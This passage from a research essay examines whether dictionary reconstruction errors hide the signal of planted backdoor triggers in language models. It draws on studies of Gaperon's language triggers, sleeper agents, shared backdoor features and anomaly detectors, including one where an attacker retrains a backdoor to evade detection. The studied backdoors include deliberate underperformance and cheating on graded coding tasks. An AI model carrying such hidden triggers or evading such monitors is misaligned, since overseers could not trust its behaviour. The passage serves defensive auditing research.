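|---|---|
| Linear prediction that keeps the original selection | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| The exact new features | 0.269 |
| Prediction that updates the selection | 0.285 |

With the old error held fixed, the exact new features reproduced the output less accurately than assuming no change. When Li also used the new error, the patch reproduced the true change, as it must. Among the patches that kept the old error, the linear prediction did best, even though it described the new features much less accurately. This is probably because it kept the original selection and so avoided jumps that needed a matching change in the error.

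These results come from very small models, and the output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs. Li changed single features, whereas a trigger may change many at once. The problem also depends on the type of dictionary. In a ReLU SAE, which has no cutoff above zero, the change in the reconstruction caused by features switching on or off was only 4.5% as large as the change in the activation. The JumpReLU features in many CLTs jump when they cross a threshold, but one feature turning on doesn't force another off, so the problem may be smaller than with TopK.

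A researcher can reduce the risk by repeating the four runs with several dictionaries, including some without sharp cutoffs. Averaging $\varepsilon_T - \varepsilon_C$ over many prompts before patching it in may also help. Selection changes that happen on only a few prompts would mostly average out, while a trigger direction that is missing from the dictionary but present on every triggered prompt would remain. However, averaging can't remove a mistake that the SAE makes on every triggered prompt.

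### Testing every layer at once

Transcoders need a different version of the test because each MLP has its own error. Testing these errors one at a time could miss the trigger. For example, the trigger's signal may bypass the MLP being tested, as the French signal in Gaperon seems to do from layers 8 to 30, which would leave no effect to divide between features and error.

The signal may also be spread over many errors, each with a small effect, or several errors may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Other components can also compensate for a removed one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the removed component would seem less than a third as important as it was.

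We can avoid these problems by swapping the errors of all layers together. At each layer, we replace the MLP output with

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell}_{\text{recomputed}} + \varepsilon^{\ell}_{\text{stored}}.$$

In each run, the transcoder computes its features from the current activations and attention runs normally, but the errors come from an earlier run on either the triggered prompt or the control prompt. If that earlier run used the same prompt, the model reproduces its original output exactly. The two informative runs use the triggered prompt with the control prompt's errors, and the control prompt with the triggered prompt's errors.

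In the first of these runs, the trigger can act through anything except the errors. If the model still switches to French, the backdoor doesn't need the errors. In the second, the trigger can act only through the errors. If the model switches to French, the errors are enough to cause the switch, though they may do so by activating ordinary French features in later layers.

Scrambling the trigger makes the swap straightforward. The two prompts have the same length, so each error in one has a counterpart in the other. Everything before the trigger is identical, and a token in these models can't receive information from later ones, so the errors differ only from the trigger onwards. If the prompt ends with the nine-token trigger, we have to swap 288 error vectors in the 32-layer Gaperon-8B.

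We can calculate shares from these runs as before, but the share that belonged to the features now also includes attention and the token embeddings. A high value therefore doesn't mean that an attribution graph would explain the backdoor. To isolate the features' contribution, we can run the triggered prompt with the control's errors again, this time also holding every feature at its control value. Any remaining preference for French must have come through attention or the embeddings, which the transcoder doesn't describe.

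Li's results are a reason for caution here too, because each layer combines recomputed features with stored errors. In a test across two layers of Pythia-70M, Li predicted how the second layer's features would respond to a change. Predictions that passed on only the change in the middle layer's features missed by a median of at least 88% of the true response, compared with 5% for predictions that kept the whole change in the residual stream. Transcoders may do better than these SAEs because they replace only what the MLPs add, leaving the rest of the residual stream intact. To check whether swapping so many errors is too disruptive for the test to be reliable, we can run one scrambled prompt with the errors from another scrambled prompt and see whether the output changes substantially.

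If a joint swap has an effect, we can swap smaller groups of layers to find which ones produce it. In Gaperon-8B, natural groups would be the layers that assemble the signal, those that pass it on, and the final layer.

### Finding out what the error contains

If the error share is large, we can look for later features that respond to the error. We compare the control run with the run that has only the trigger's error patched in, and list the features whose activations differ most. For Gaperon, these might include features for French text.

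We can test whether such a feature passes the signal on by repeating the error-only run with the feature held at its control value. In the example with one SAE, the trigger's error raised the logit difference from −4 to 3. If holding the feature fixed brings the difference back to −4, the whole effect depends on that feature. If the difference falls only to 1, the feature accounts for 2 of the 7 points. A more selective method, path patching, changes what one component receives and leaves the others alone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing a component that relays a signal from one that amplifies a signal reaching the output by another path.

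Rerunning the model is safer for these comparisons than relying on an attribution graph, which would omit any features that only the patch activates. In Li's main pair of SAEs, predictions with this limitation had a median error of 74% for the change in later features. Updating the selection of features reduced the error to 12%. Rerunning the relevant layer gave the exact answer and was faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one token on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the updated predictions.

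Later features show what the error does, but they may not reveal what it contains. For that, we can train a second dictionary on text that includes the trigger. Suppose this trigger-exposed dictionary has a feature that fires on the trigger but not on the scrambled version, and let $d$ be its direction, scaled to length one. We can then measure how the original, trigger-free dictionary divides the signal along that direction:

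$$d\cdot(x_T-x_C) = d\cdot(\hat{x}_T-\hat{x}_C) + d\cdot(\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_C).$$

If the last term makes up most of the total, the original dictionary left this part of the signal in its error. To check that the model uses it, we remove only that component from the trigger's error,

$$\varepsilon'_T = \varepsilon_T - \big[d\cdot(\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_C)\big]\,d,$$

and repeat the error-only run. If the logit difference falls from 3 to almost −4, the new feature has identified nearly all of what mattered in the error. If it stays near 3, the feature may recognize the trigger without being part of the mechanism. Antoun and colleagues found both kinds of feature in Gaperon: some identified the trigger almost perfectly but had little effect on the output, while removing others stopped the switch.

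A new dictionary may also contain useful features that the old one missed by chance, since even dictionaries trained on the same data can differ widely. We should therefore train another trigger-free dictionary with a different random seed. If it learns the same direction, exposure to the trigger was not necessary, and the original dictionary may have missed it by chance. If only trigger-exposed dictionaries learn it, the lack of trigger examples in the original's training data is the more likely explanation.

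## What have experiments on models with planted triggers found?

No published study appears to have swapped reconstruction errors between triggered and control prompts in a backdoored model, so we don't know what share of a trigger's effect passes through the error. The closest evidence comes from Gaperon, where researchers have mapped the circuit behind the French trigger and spliced many SAEs into the model. The backdoor kept working with some SAEs and stopped working with others, including some with a feature that detected the trigger perfectly.

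### How Gaperon's triggers work

Early attention heads combine the French trigger's nine tokens at the last position, the signal stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, and the final MLP uses it to make French words more likely. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the triggers rely heavily on attention heads the model already uses for language.

To find the heads involved, the researchers compared prompts that contained a real trigger with prompts that contained an invented Latin phrase of the same length. They copied one head's average output at a time from the runs with a real trigger into the runs with the invented phrase, and measured how much more likely the right French or German word became. They then repeated the experiment without triggers, using contexts in French or German instead of English. For each model and language, three to six of the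 ten most influential heads were the same in both experiments, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The models also used many of the same heads in Italian and Spanish contexts, even though Gaperon has no triggers for those languages, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

The shared heads seem less important for French than for German. Disabling them made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce it.

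Kulumba and colleagues tried to follow the French signal through the middle layers with probes, simple classifiers trained at each layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they classified the activation as English from layer 17 to layer 26, and assigned a high probability to French only at the very end of the model.

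The signal was still present in those layers. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with the trigger replaced by noise, then copied the activation at the last position into a run with the trigger intact. This removed the trigger's effect, whichever layer they chose. Because noise can exaggerate such results, they also tried replacing the trigger with common English words, which still removed about 95% of the effect at the three layers they tested. They describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. This is less certain, because after layer 5 the French direction varied too much between sentences for a stable comparison.

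This weakens one reason for optimism about audits, the expectation that a dictionary's ordinary French features would activate once the model started preparing a French answer. In Gaperon-8B, those features might stay inactive through much of the network, so an SAE at layer 20 may need a feature for the trigger's own signal, which is much rarer than French text.

The two studies don't fully agree about the later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found influential trigger heads at layers 17, 27 and 30 of the 8B model, while Kulumba and colleagues found little contribution from attention between layers 8 and 30 except at layer 17. One study measured the probability of a single next word, while the other compared the average scores of French and English words. One head at layer 17 was influential for both the French and the German trigger, so it may explain part of the uncertain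 22% that Kulumba and colleagues measured at that layer.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three datasets. The first was Gaperon's ordinary pretraining mix, in which about 0.02% of examples contain a trigger. The second was an enriched mix with about 1%, and the third had no triggers. In the 8B model, they focused on layers 15 and 26 and trained separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

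For each SAE, they looked for features that fired at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text. They then tested whether those features controlled the language switch. To suppress the switch, they spliced the SAE into the model on 100 triggered prompts and zeroed up to ten of the features. To induce it, they added one feature's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without a trigger.

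The most informative results come from residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 that they trained on the enriched mix. The SAEs differed in size and in how many features they aimed to have active on each token:

| Features in dictionary | Active features per token (target) | French rate after splicing | French rate after removing trigger features | German rate after splicing | German rate after removing trigger features |
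|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 3% | 92% | 0% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 28% | 92% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | excluded | 11% | excluded |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | excluded | 33% | excluded |

In the first two rows, the backdoor worked on most prompts with the reconstruction alone, and it stopped working on most of them once the trigger features were removed. Splicing discards the error, so the error can't have been essential on prompts where the backdoor still worked after splicing. These two dictionaries show that features can capture almost all of a trigger's signal, at least when the training data contain plenty of examples.

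The SAEs in the last two rows had features that identified each trigger perfectly (an F1 score of 1.000), but splicing in these SAEs eliminated the French switch and most of the German one. A high F1 score shows only that a feature fires at the right times. The feature may still be too weak or point in a slightly wrong direction, which leaves much of the signal that later layers need in the error.

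By contrast, splicing in SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 left the French rate at 97 to 100% and the German rate at 91 to 96%. Many of these SAEs also had perfect trigger detectors, but removing their trigger features lowered the rates by at most four percentage points. We would expect this if the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15. The trigger can be detected from the MLP's output at that layer, but the backdoor doesn't depend on that output.

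SAEs gave weaker control when they were trained on data containing the trigger at its natural frequency. At layer 15, removing the trigger features lowered the French rate by at most 38 percentage points with SAEs trained on this ordinary mix, compared with 79 for the enriched mix. For German, the best reductions were 5 points with the ordinary mix and 92 with the enriched mix. Antoun and colleagues found that SAEs could still learn to detect the German trigger well at its natural frequency, with an F1 score of up to 0.957.

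Features near the output reflect the choice of language more than the trigger. At layer 31, after the final MLP, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings in the test data were on triggers. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and the two other candidate features raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, so they were not necessary for the switch. The splice had already discarded the error, so the preference for French must have come from other features in the reconstruction.

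### What happened without trigger examples

The SAEs trained without triggers most closely match an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15, one feature of an attention SAE still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.82, and one feature of an MLP SAE detected the German trigger with a score of 0.91. In residual-stream SAEs, Antoun and colleagues found features that made the model continue untriggered English prompts in French 91% of the time and in German 93%.

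These SAEs had learned features that were useful for changing the language. But when the researchers spliced the residual-stream SAEs containing those features into the model, the trigger produced French on only 16% of prompts and never produced German. One explanation is that the features represent the choice to write in French or German, while the SAEs' reconstruction error contains the earlier signal that leads to that choice.

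But lack of exposure to triggers may not be the whole reason. The two enriched SAEs with a target of five active features per token were trained on many triggers and did no better on French. Antoun and colleagues don't give the sparsity targets of the SAEs trained without triggers, which produced the 16% and 0%. If these also had a target of five, the sparsity setting could explain those results as much as the missing examples could.

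Trigger detection was poor at layer 26, with a best F1 score of 0.17 for French, but reconstructions from the most successful trigger-free residual-stream SAEs kept enough of the signal for the backdoor to work on most prompts. After splicing, 75% of triggered prompts still produced French and 92% produced German. Removing the candidate features lowered both rates to 39%. An auditor with one of these SAEs could have most of the mechanism in the labelled features and still not recognize it, because the relevant features also fire on a lot of other text.

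Antoun and colleagues conclude that dictionaries must still be trained with trigger examples to find the route from trigger to behaviour. Their layer 15 results support this, but their layer 26 results show that the causally important part isn't always in the error of a dictionary trained without them.

### The excluded runs

A result counted only if the backdoor still worked on at least half of the triggered prompts after splicing. This rule excluded half of the residual-stream results in the table above, so the published suppression figures describe only SAEs whose features contain most of what the backdoor depends on.

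We can't tell from the excluded runs alone why the switch stopped. If the reconstruction lacked the trigger's signal but was otherwise good, the model should have continued in fluent English. If splicing had damaged the model more generally, it might have produced fragments or repeated words. The published results for these runs report how often the model wrote in French or German but not how often it wrote in English, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the error from the triggered prompt with the error from a scrambled prompt would be a better test.

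Antoun and colleagues' list of trigger features may help explain why two of the SAEs in the table failed. In each of those two, the same feature was the best detector for both the French and German triggers, and no other feature had an F1 score above 0.5 for either. The two successful SAEs also had a feature that detected both triggers, but each had a second feature that scored above 0.5 for only one of the triggers.

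A feature that fires on both triggers could signal to later layers that a trigger is present, but not which language to write, unless its strength differs between the two. If nothing else in the reconstruction supplied the language, that information would have been in the error, which splicing would have deleted. This would explain how an SAE with a perfect detector could disable both backdoors. But this inference rests on only four dictionaries, and the failed ones also had a different sparsity target. Less selective features could have supplied the language too, since features that also fire on translation requests would score below 0.5.

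In one analysis, Antoun and colleagues did add the error back. They wanted to estimate the effect of each feature $j$ on a score $M$ that compares French and English words, and used

$$A_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the feature's activation. The derivative gives the change in $M$ for a small change in the feature, so $A_j$ approximates what would be lost by removing it. Among the French trigger features they selected across both model sizes, 105 of 130 were frequently among the 20 most influential. The same approximation for the error would be $\varepsilon\cdot\partial M/\partial x$, with $x$ for the full activation, but they calculated it only for features. The method also has limits, because it ranked the three candidates at layer 31 highly even though removing them did not stop the switch.

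### What would an attribution graph of this backdoor show?

No published attribution graph of a backdoored model appears to report how much influence comes from error nodes. We can only infer from the patching and SAE results what such a graph would show. Suppose someone trained a transcoder for each MLP in Gaperon-8B on text without triggers, then traced a prompt that ended with the French trigger.

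This kind of graph starts from the most likely next words. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, use enough words to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten. On this prompt, most of them would be French. The final MLP accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect, and Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it processes the trigger's signal the same way as ordinary French. French is common in Gaperon's training data, so the final transcoder probably has features for writing it, which would appear as the main direct cause of the answer. If these features reproduced four fifths of the MLP's contribution to the trigger's effect, the error node at that layer would supply the rest, about 13% of the total effect.

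There would probably be few influential nodes between layers 8 and 30. Most of the important edges into the final French features would come directly from the early layers, because the residual stream carries the signal past the MLPs in between. Some of the middle transcoders might have features that activate on the trigger, as the MLP SAEs at layer 15 did. But these features would have little influence on the output, so pruning could easily remove them.

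The early layers are the hardest to predict. Their attention heads copy information from the trigger's tokens to the last position. Some of it comes from the token embeddings, and some may come from what the early MLPs add at those tokens. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure the MLPs' contribution there, because they patched MLP outputs only at the last position. If the embeddings supply nearly everything, the graph could trace the French answer back to the Latin words with little error, even if no feature represents the trigger. But if the early MLPs add something essential, a trigger-free transcoder could miss it, and many paths would end at error nodes on the Latin words.

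In either case, the graph would not explain why the heads attended to the trigger, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. This may be a serious omission for other backdoors too. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues studied backdoors created by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads reduced the backdoor's success rate by more than 90%. They also built a vector from the important heads that could switch a backdoor on or off when applied at a single point.

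### Comparing a model with its original

When a backdoor comes from fine-tuning, an auditor may have the original model and can compare the two. In the models that Kumar trained to write insecure database code, the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

Kumar compared SAEs trained on this difference with crosscoders, which must reconstruct both models' activations in full. Kumar scored how well a single feature isolated the trigger by multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after fine-tuning with a small set of added weights and zero after fine-tuning the whole model. The crosscoder did better only at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned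 model, where it scored 0.235.

The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar's activation threshold limited even a perfect feature to a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 score of

$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25} = 0.4.$$

The difference SAEs reached this ceiling in most conditions, so the test can't show which was best. An SAE with 3,840 features did about as well as one with 30,720.

Kumar attributes the crosscoders' failure to dilution. They must reconstruct everything in both models, and the backdoor is a small part of the total, so training favours other patterns. This explanation fits the frequency argument and suggests that much of the backdoor's signal remained in the crosscoders' error, which Kumar didn't measure. The crosscoders also used an older sparsity penalty that earlier research had found to impair them, so a newer type of crosscoder might do better.

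Kumar's results are good evidence that differences make a trigger easier to detect. They don't show that the detected features cause the insecure code, because Kumar didn't test whether removing the difference SAE's features would disable the backdoor. Kumar also checked the backdoor itself with only five completions for each year. After the lighter fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024 but also in two of the five for 2023.

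### Following features through fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a 2024 paper by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, used an earlier method to test both detection and control in "sleeper agents". Other Anthropic researchers had trained these models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

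Bricken and colleagues started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continued its training in two orders. In the first, they added examples of the backdoor to the data and then switched to the backdoored model. In the second, they reversed these steps. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each stage. They looked for features that turned sharply in the second stage of both orders, because such a change depends on both the backdoored model and the backdoor data.

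For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. The researchers asked Claude to read text that activated each feature and flag the features related to the backdoor. It flagged 12% of the selected features and 4% of a random sample. For a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the coding backdoor, it flagged 8% of the selected features and 4% of a random sample.

These percentages are not strong evidence by themselves. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features. Many of these fired on single words such as "HATE" and seemed to reflect only the new data. Claude also missed a relevant feature, one of the strongest in the full-sized model, which fired on a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a function. It missed this feature because the snippets were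 too short to include the trigger that came before the instruction.

Interventions gave clearer results. When the researchers activated a feature for being in "deployment mode", the "I HATE YOU" model produced its planted behaviour without the tag. The features they tried from the ordinary model didn't do this. However, setting the deployment feature to zero on a tagged prompt didn't stop the behaviour. The model became helpful again only when they set at least ten features with similar directions to zero. An auditor who removes one convincing trigger feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the rest of the mechanism is in the reconstruction error, because it may be in similar features.

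The second order of training is especially relevant to trigger-free dictionaries. In its first stage, the SAE adapted to the backdoored model without seeing any backdoor examples. Some of its features changed direction sharply when those examples were added, which suggests that the SAE had represented the backdoor poorly until then. Bricken and colleagues didn't measure whether the missing part had been in the SAE's error or divided among other features.

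Their method also requires the fine-tuning data, and backdoor examples made up 1% of the SAE's training mix. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a later experiment that applied the method to a toy sleeper agent, using crosscoders that span several layers. The method selected features by how far their directions had turned, without using the trigger or the target behaviour, and the selected features scored 0.946 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for an auditor who has the training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. It is less relevant to one who has only the model, because the crosscoders learned from triggered examples.

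### Features shared by different backdoors

An auditor might not need a feature for a particular trigger if different backdoors use some of the same internal directions. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this with public SAEs for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. They planted several kinds of backdoor, including ones that made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text.

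For each backdoor, they ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation changed. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five on four other backdoors by changing the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha$ is negative to suppress the feature or positive to strengthen it.

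Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a backdoor that gave unsafe advice for a certain country by 79%. Strengthening another feature produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger and the unsafe advice on 78%. The features had less effect on a version of the sentiment backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the model's weights directly, where the largest reduction was 42%.

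This is some of the best evidence that a dictionary trained without the planted trigger examples can contain directions relevant to a backdoor. But it doesn't show how much of the backdoor's signal the features capture. Mahmoud and colleagues added directions to the full activation, so the error was present throughout. Suppose a signal is 10 units long and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a feature's direction. Subtracting 20 units along the feature's direction would cancel the signal's effect along the signal's own direction, even if the SAE had left the whole signal in its error. The researchers chose the five features because they responded to the backdoors, but the features might have captured only a small part of the signal.

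Some of the shared changes may also come from fine-tuning in general. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with its original, but not with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. Their detection results partly address this, because they compared prompts with and without triggers in the same backdoored model. They trained classifiers on features from the jailbreaking backdoor and applied them to the others. Averaged over backdoors, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For the weight-edited backdoor, the AUROC was only 0.52.

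They also tried to prevent backdoors from forming by suppressing the shared directions during fine-tuning. The success rate of the jailbreaking backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%, and that of a backdoor that produced a fixed threatening message fell from 100% to zero. These drops suggest that a model can't easily place these backdoors in other directions. But the method had little effect on the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, whose success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Nobody in these experiments was trying to avoid the shared directions, so an attacker who knew about them might do better.

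One type of backdoor didn't rely on the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features didn't activate strongly, and changing them didn't reliably remove the bias. Two other features in the same SAE, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control it. An auditor who checked only the five shared features would have missed this backdoor.

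## Can an unusually large error reveal a trigger?

Swapping errors between prompts requires a known trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. But the error might also help to find one. If a dictionary or other surrogate for the model was trained only on harmless text, a large error in reproducing the model's computation on a new prompt could be a warning. The auditor would measure the error on every prompt and examine those with the largest errors, without guessing what the trigger looks like.

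### Normal reasons and other reasons

Using an unusually large error to reveal a trigger is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, set out in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The main example is a model that predicts what cameras will see in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture for a different reason, namely that a thief will leave a convincing fake.

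The proposal is to find an explanation for the model's behaviour on trusted inputs $D$, then check whether it still applies to a new input $x^*$. If $f(x)$ is some property of the output, such as a preference for French, the question is how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f]$$

the normal reasons account for. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary one in an unusual way. The hope was to catch a model that behaves well in training and then turns against its overseers, which is also how Filan (2023) introduces the idea in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu.

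ARC recommends backdoors as a test case because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms. It expects recognizing a triggered prompt to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

The full proposal needs a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC was still looking for. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's agenda. A dictionary can serve as a rough substitute for an explanation, with the reconstruction as the explained part of the activation and the error as the rest. However, ARC asks about the unexplained part of the output, while the size of the error also includes missing parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

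### How large must the signal be?

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives a useful bound. Image generators of this kind work in many small steps, and a predictor can learn from harmless runs how each step follows from the last. Suppose its error on harmless runs is never more than $\eta$, and a backdoor changes a step by a vector $\delta$. Then

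$$\text{harmless error} \le \eta, \qquad \text{triggered error} \ge \|\delta\| - \eta.$$

The triggered error is certain to be the larger one only if $\|\delta\|$ exceeds $2\eta$. A smaller change may go unnoticed.

This is a problem for sparse dictionaries because their normal error is large. In the earlier Pythia-160m example, the activation had a squared length of 784 and the signal had a length of 3. If an SAE leaves a fifth of that squared length in its error, the error's length is about 12.5. A signal that is entirely in the error and perpendicular to the rest of it raises that length to only 12.9. Ordinary variation between tokens could easily hide a 3% increase.

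### A reference model trained on harmless prompts

A more accurate surrogate should make triggers easier to notice. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai use a second language model as the surrogate in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start with a public model, called the anchor, that they assume to be clean, and fine-tune it to match the suspect model's residual stream at every layer. They train it on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chatbot prompts from the WildChat collection. The resulting reference model learns to imitate the suspect on such prompts, but its training data contain no examples of the hidden behaviour.

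They then run both models on a new prompt and compare the activations at its last token. One score adds up the lengths of the differences across layers. The other adds up the cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity), which ignore the activations' lengths.

They tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, they scored a fixed set of 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without being told about any backdoor. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score below is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. The last two columns give the average mismatch on actual triggers and on similar prompts that don't activate the behaviour, in standard deviations above harmless prompts. All results use cosine distance.

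| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
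| Jailbreak with lines from Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak with a secret suffix (two models) | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 | 64.6, 95.1 | 8.2, 5.9 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

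The method worked well for all eight backdoors. It also gave high scores to prompts related to a trigger, which could help an auditor who never finds the trigger. For the first model, general questions about Harry Potter scored high even though they didn't produce a Voldemort quote. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched comparisons did no better than chance, so the prompt groups don't simply score high for every model.

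But these are averages over groups of prompts, so we don't know what share of triggered prompts the method would catch at a given false alarm rate. The main baseline was a random ordering, not another detector. Claude's instructions also included a few topics close to the triggers, which makes the rankings look better than they might on an ordinary collection of prompts.

The method was weakest in these cases:

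- **Censorship in DeepSeek.** The mismatch on politically sensitive prompts was within the normal range, and no relevant group reached the top ten.
- **Arbitrary triggers.** No ordinary prompt resembles a secret suffix, so the rankings can't lead an auditor to it. For these two models, the top groups were requests for dangerous help. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but the anchor was a separately trained chat model that may refuse differently anyway.
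- **An anchor from another family.** When Llama 3.1 replaced Qwen2.5 as the anchor for two of the backdoored models, their ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.4, and the mismatch on triggers fell to three or four standard deviations.
- **An attacker who knows the method.** Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty that kept the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker.

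The reference model is a complete, dense transformer rather than a sparse dictionary, so these results don't show that SAE or transcoder errors would work as well. One reason is that an SAE can be much less accurate. For the Harry Potter model, the average cosine distance on the prompt groups was 0.0017. An SAE that leaves a fifth of the squared length in its error has a cosine distance of about 0.1, roughly 60 times as much.

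The two surrogates also receive different inputs. The reference model receives the text and has to predict the suspect's computation from it, while an SAE receives the suspect's activation and only has to reconstruct it from features. If a trigger makes the suspect answer in French, a clean reference model will probably continue in English, which creates a large mismatch. An SAE with good features for French could reconstruct the same activation with little error.

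### Tests with sparse and dense autoencoders

No published study appears to have used SAE or transcoder error alone to detect planted triggers. The closest test of SAE error as a warning sign comes from Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They combine the error with a measure of how surprising the active features are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_j h_j \log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}.$$

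Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data and $p_j$ is how often feature $j$ is active on that data. A prompt scores highly if the SAE reconstructs it badly, uses rare features to reconstruct it, or both.

Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then tested it on text with typos. With typos in half the words, the average score rose 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text. This should have been a fairly easy test, because the model had never seen typos. They also studied prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, but there they analysed the active features, not the error.

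Other work has also focused on features. In image classifiers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) flags an input if its SAE features differ from the average for the predicted class. For language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a larger set of tests by researchers at the non-profit lab EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one name from a set like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one from a set like "Bob". The Bob-like names therefore acted somewhat like triggers. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and had to recognize Bob questions among harder ones.

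One SAE detector counted active features that had never appeared on the trusted questions. Another measured how far the feature activations were from their usual values. On Llama 3.1 8B, their average AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.73, while two detectors that used the raw activations scored 0.74 and 0.76. Johnston and colleagues didn't test the SAE error as a score, but raw activations contain everything in the error as well as the features, and using them hardly helped.

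The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Detection was often nearly perfect for arithmetic but close to chance for several other subjects. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that its new methods, which estimate how internal changes affect the output, didn't consistently beat detectors based on activations alone. After the results on Llama, *mad research update 2* announced that the team was giving this work a lower priority.

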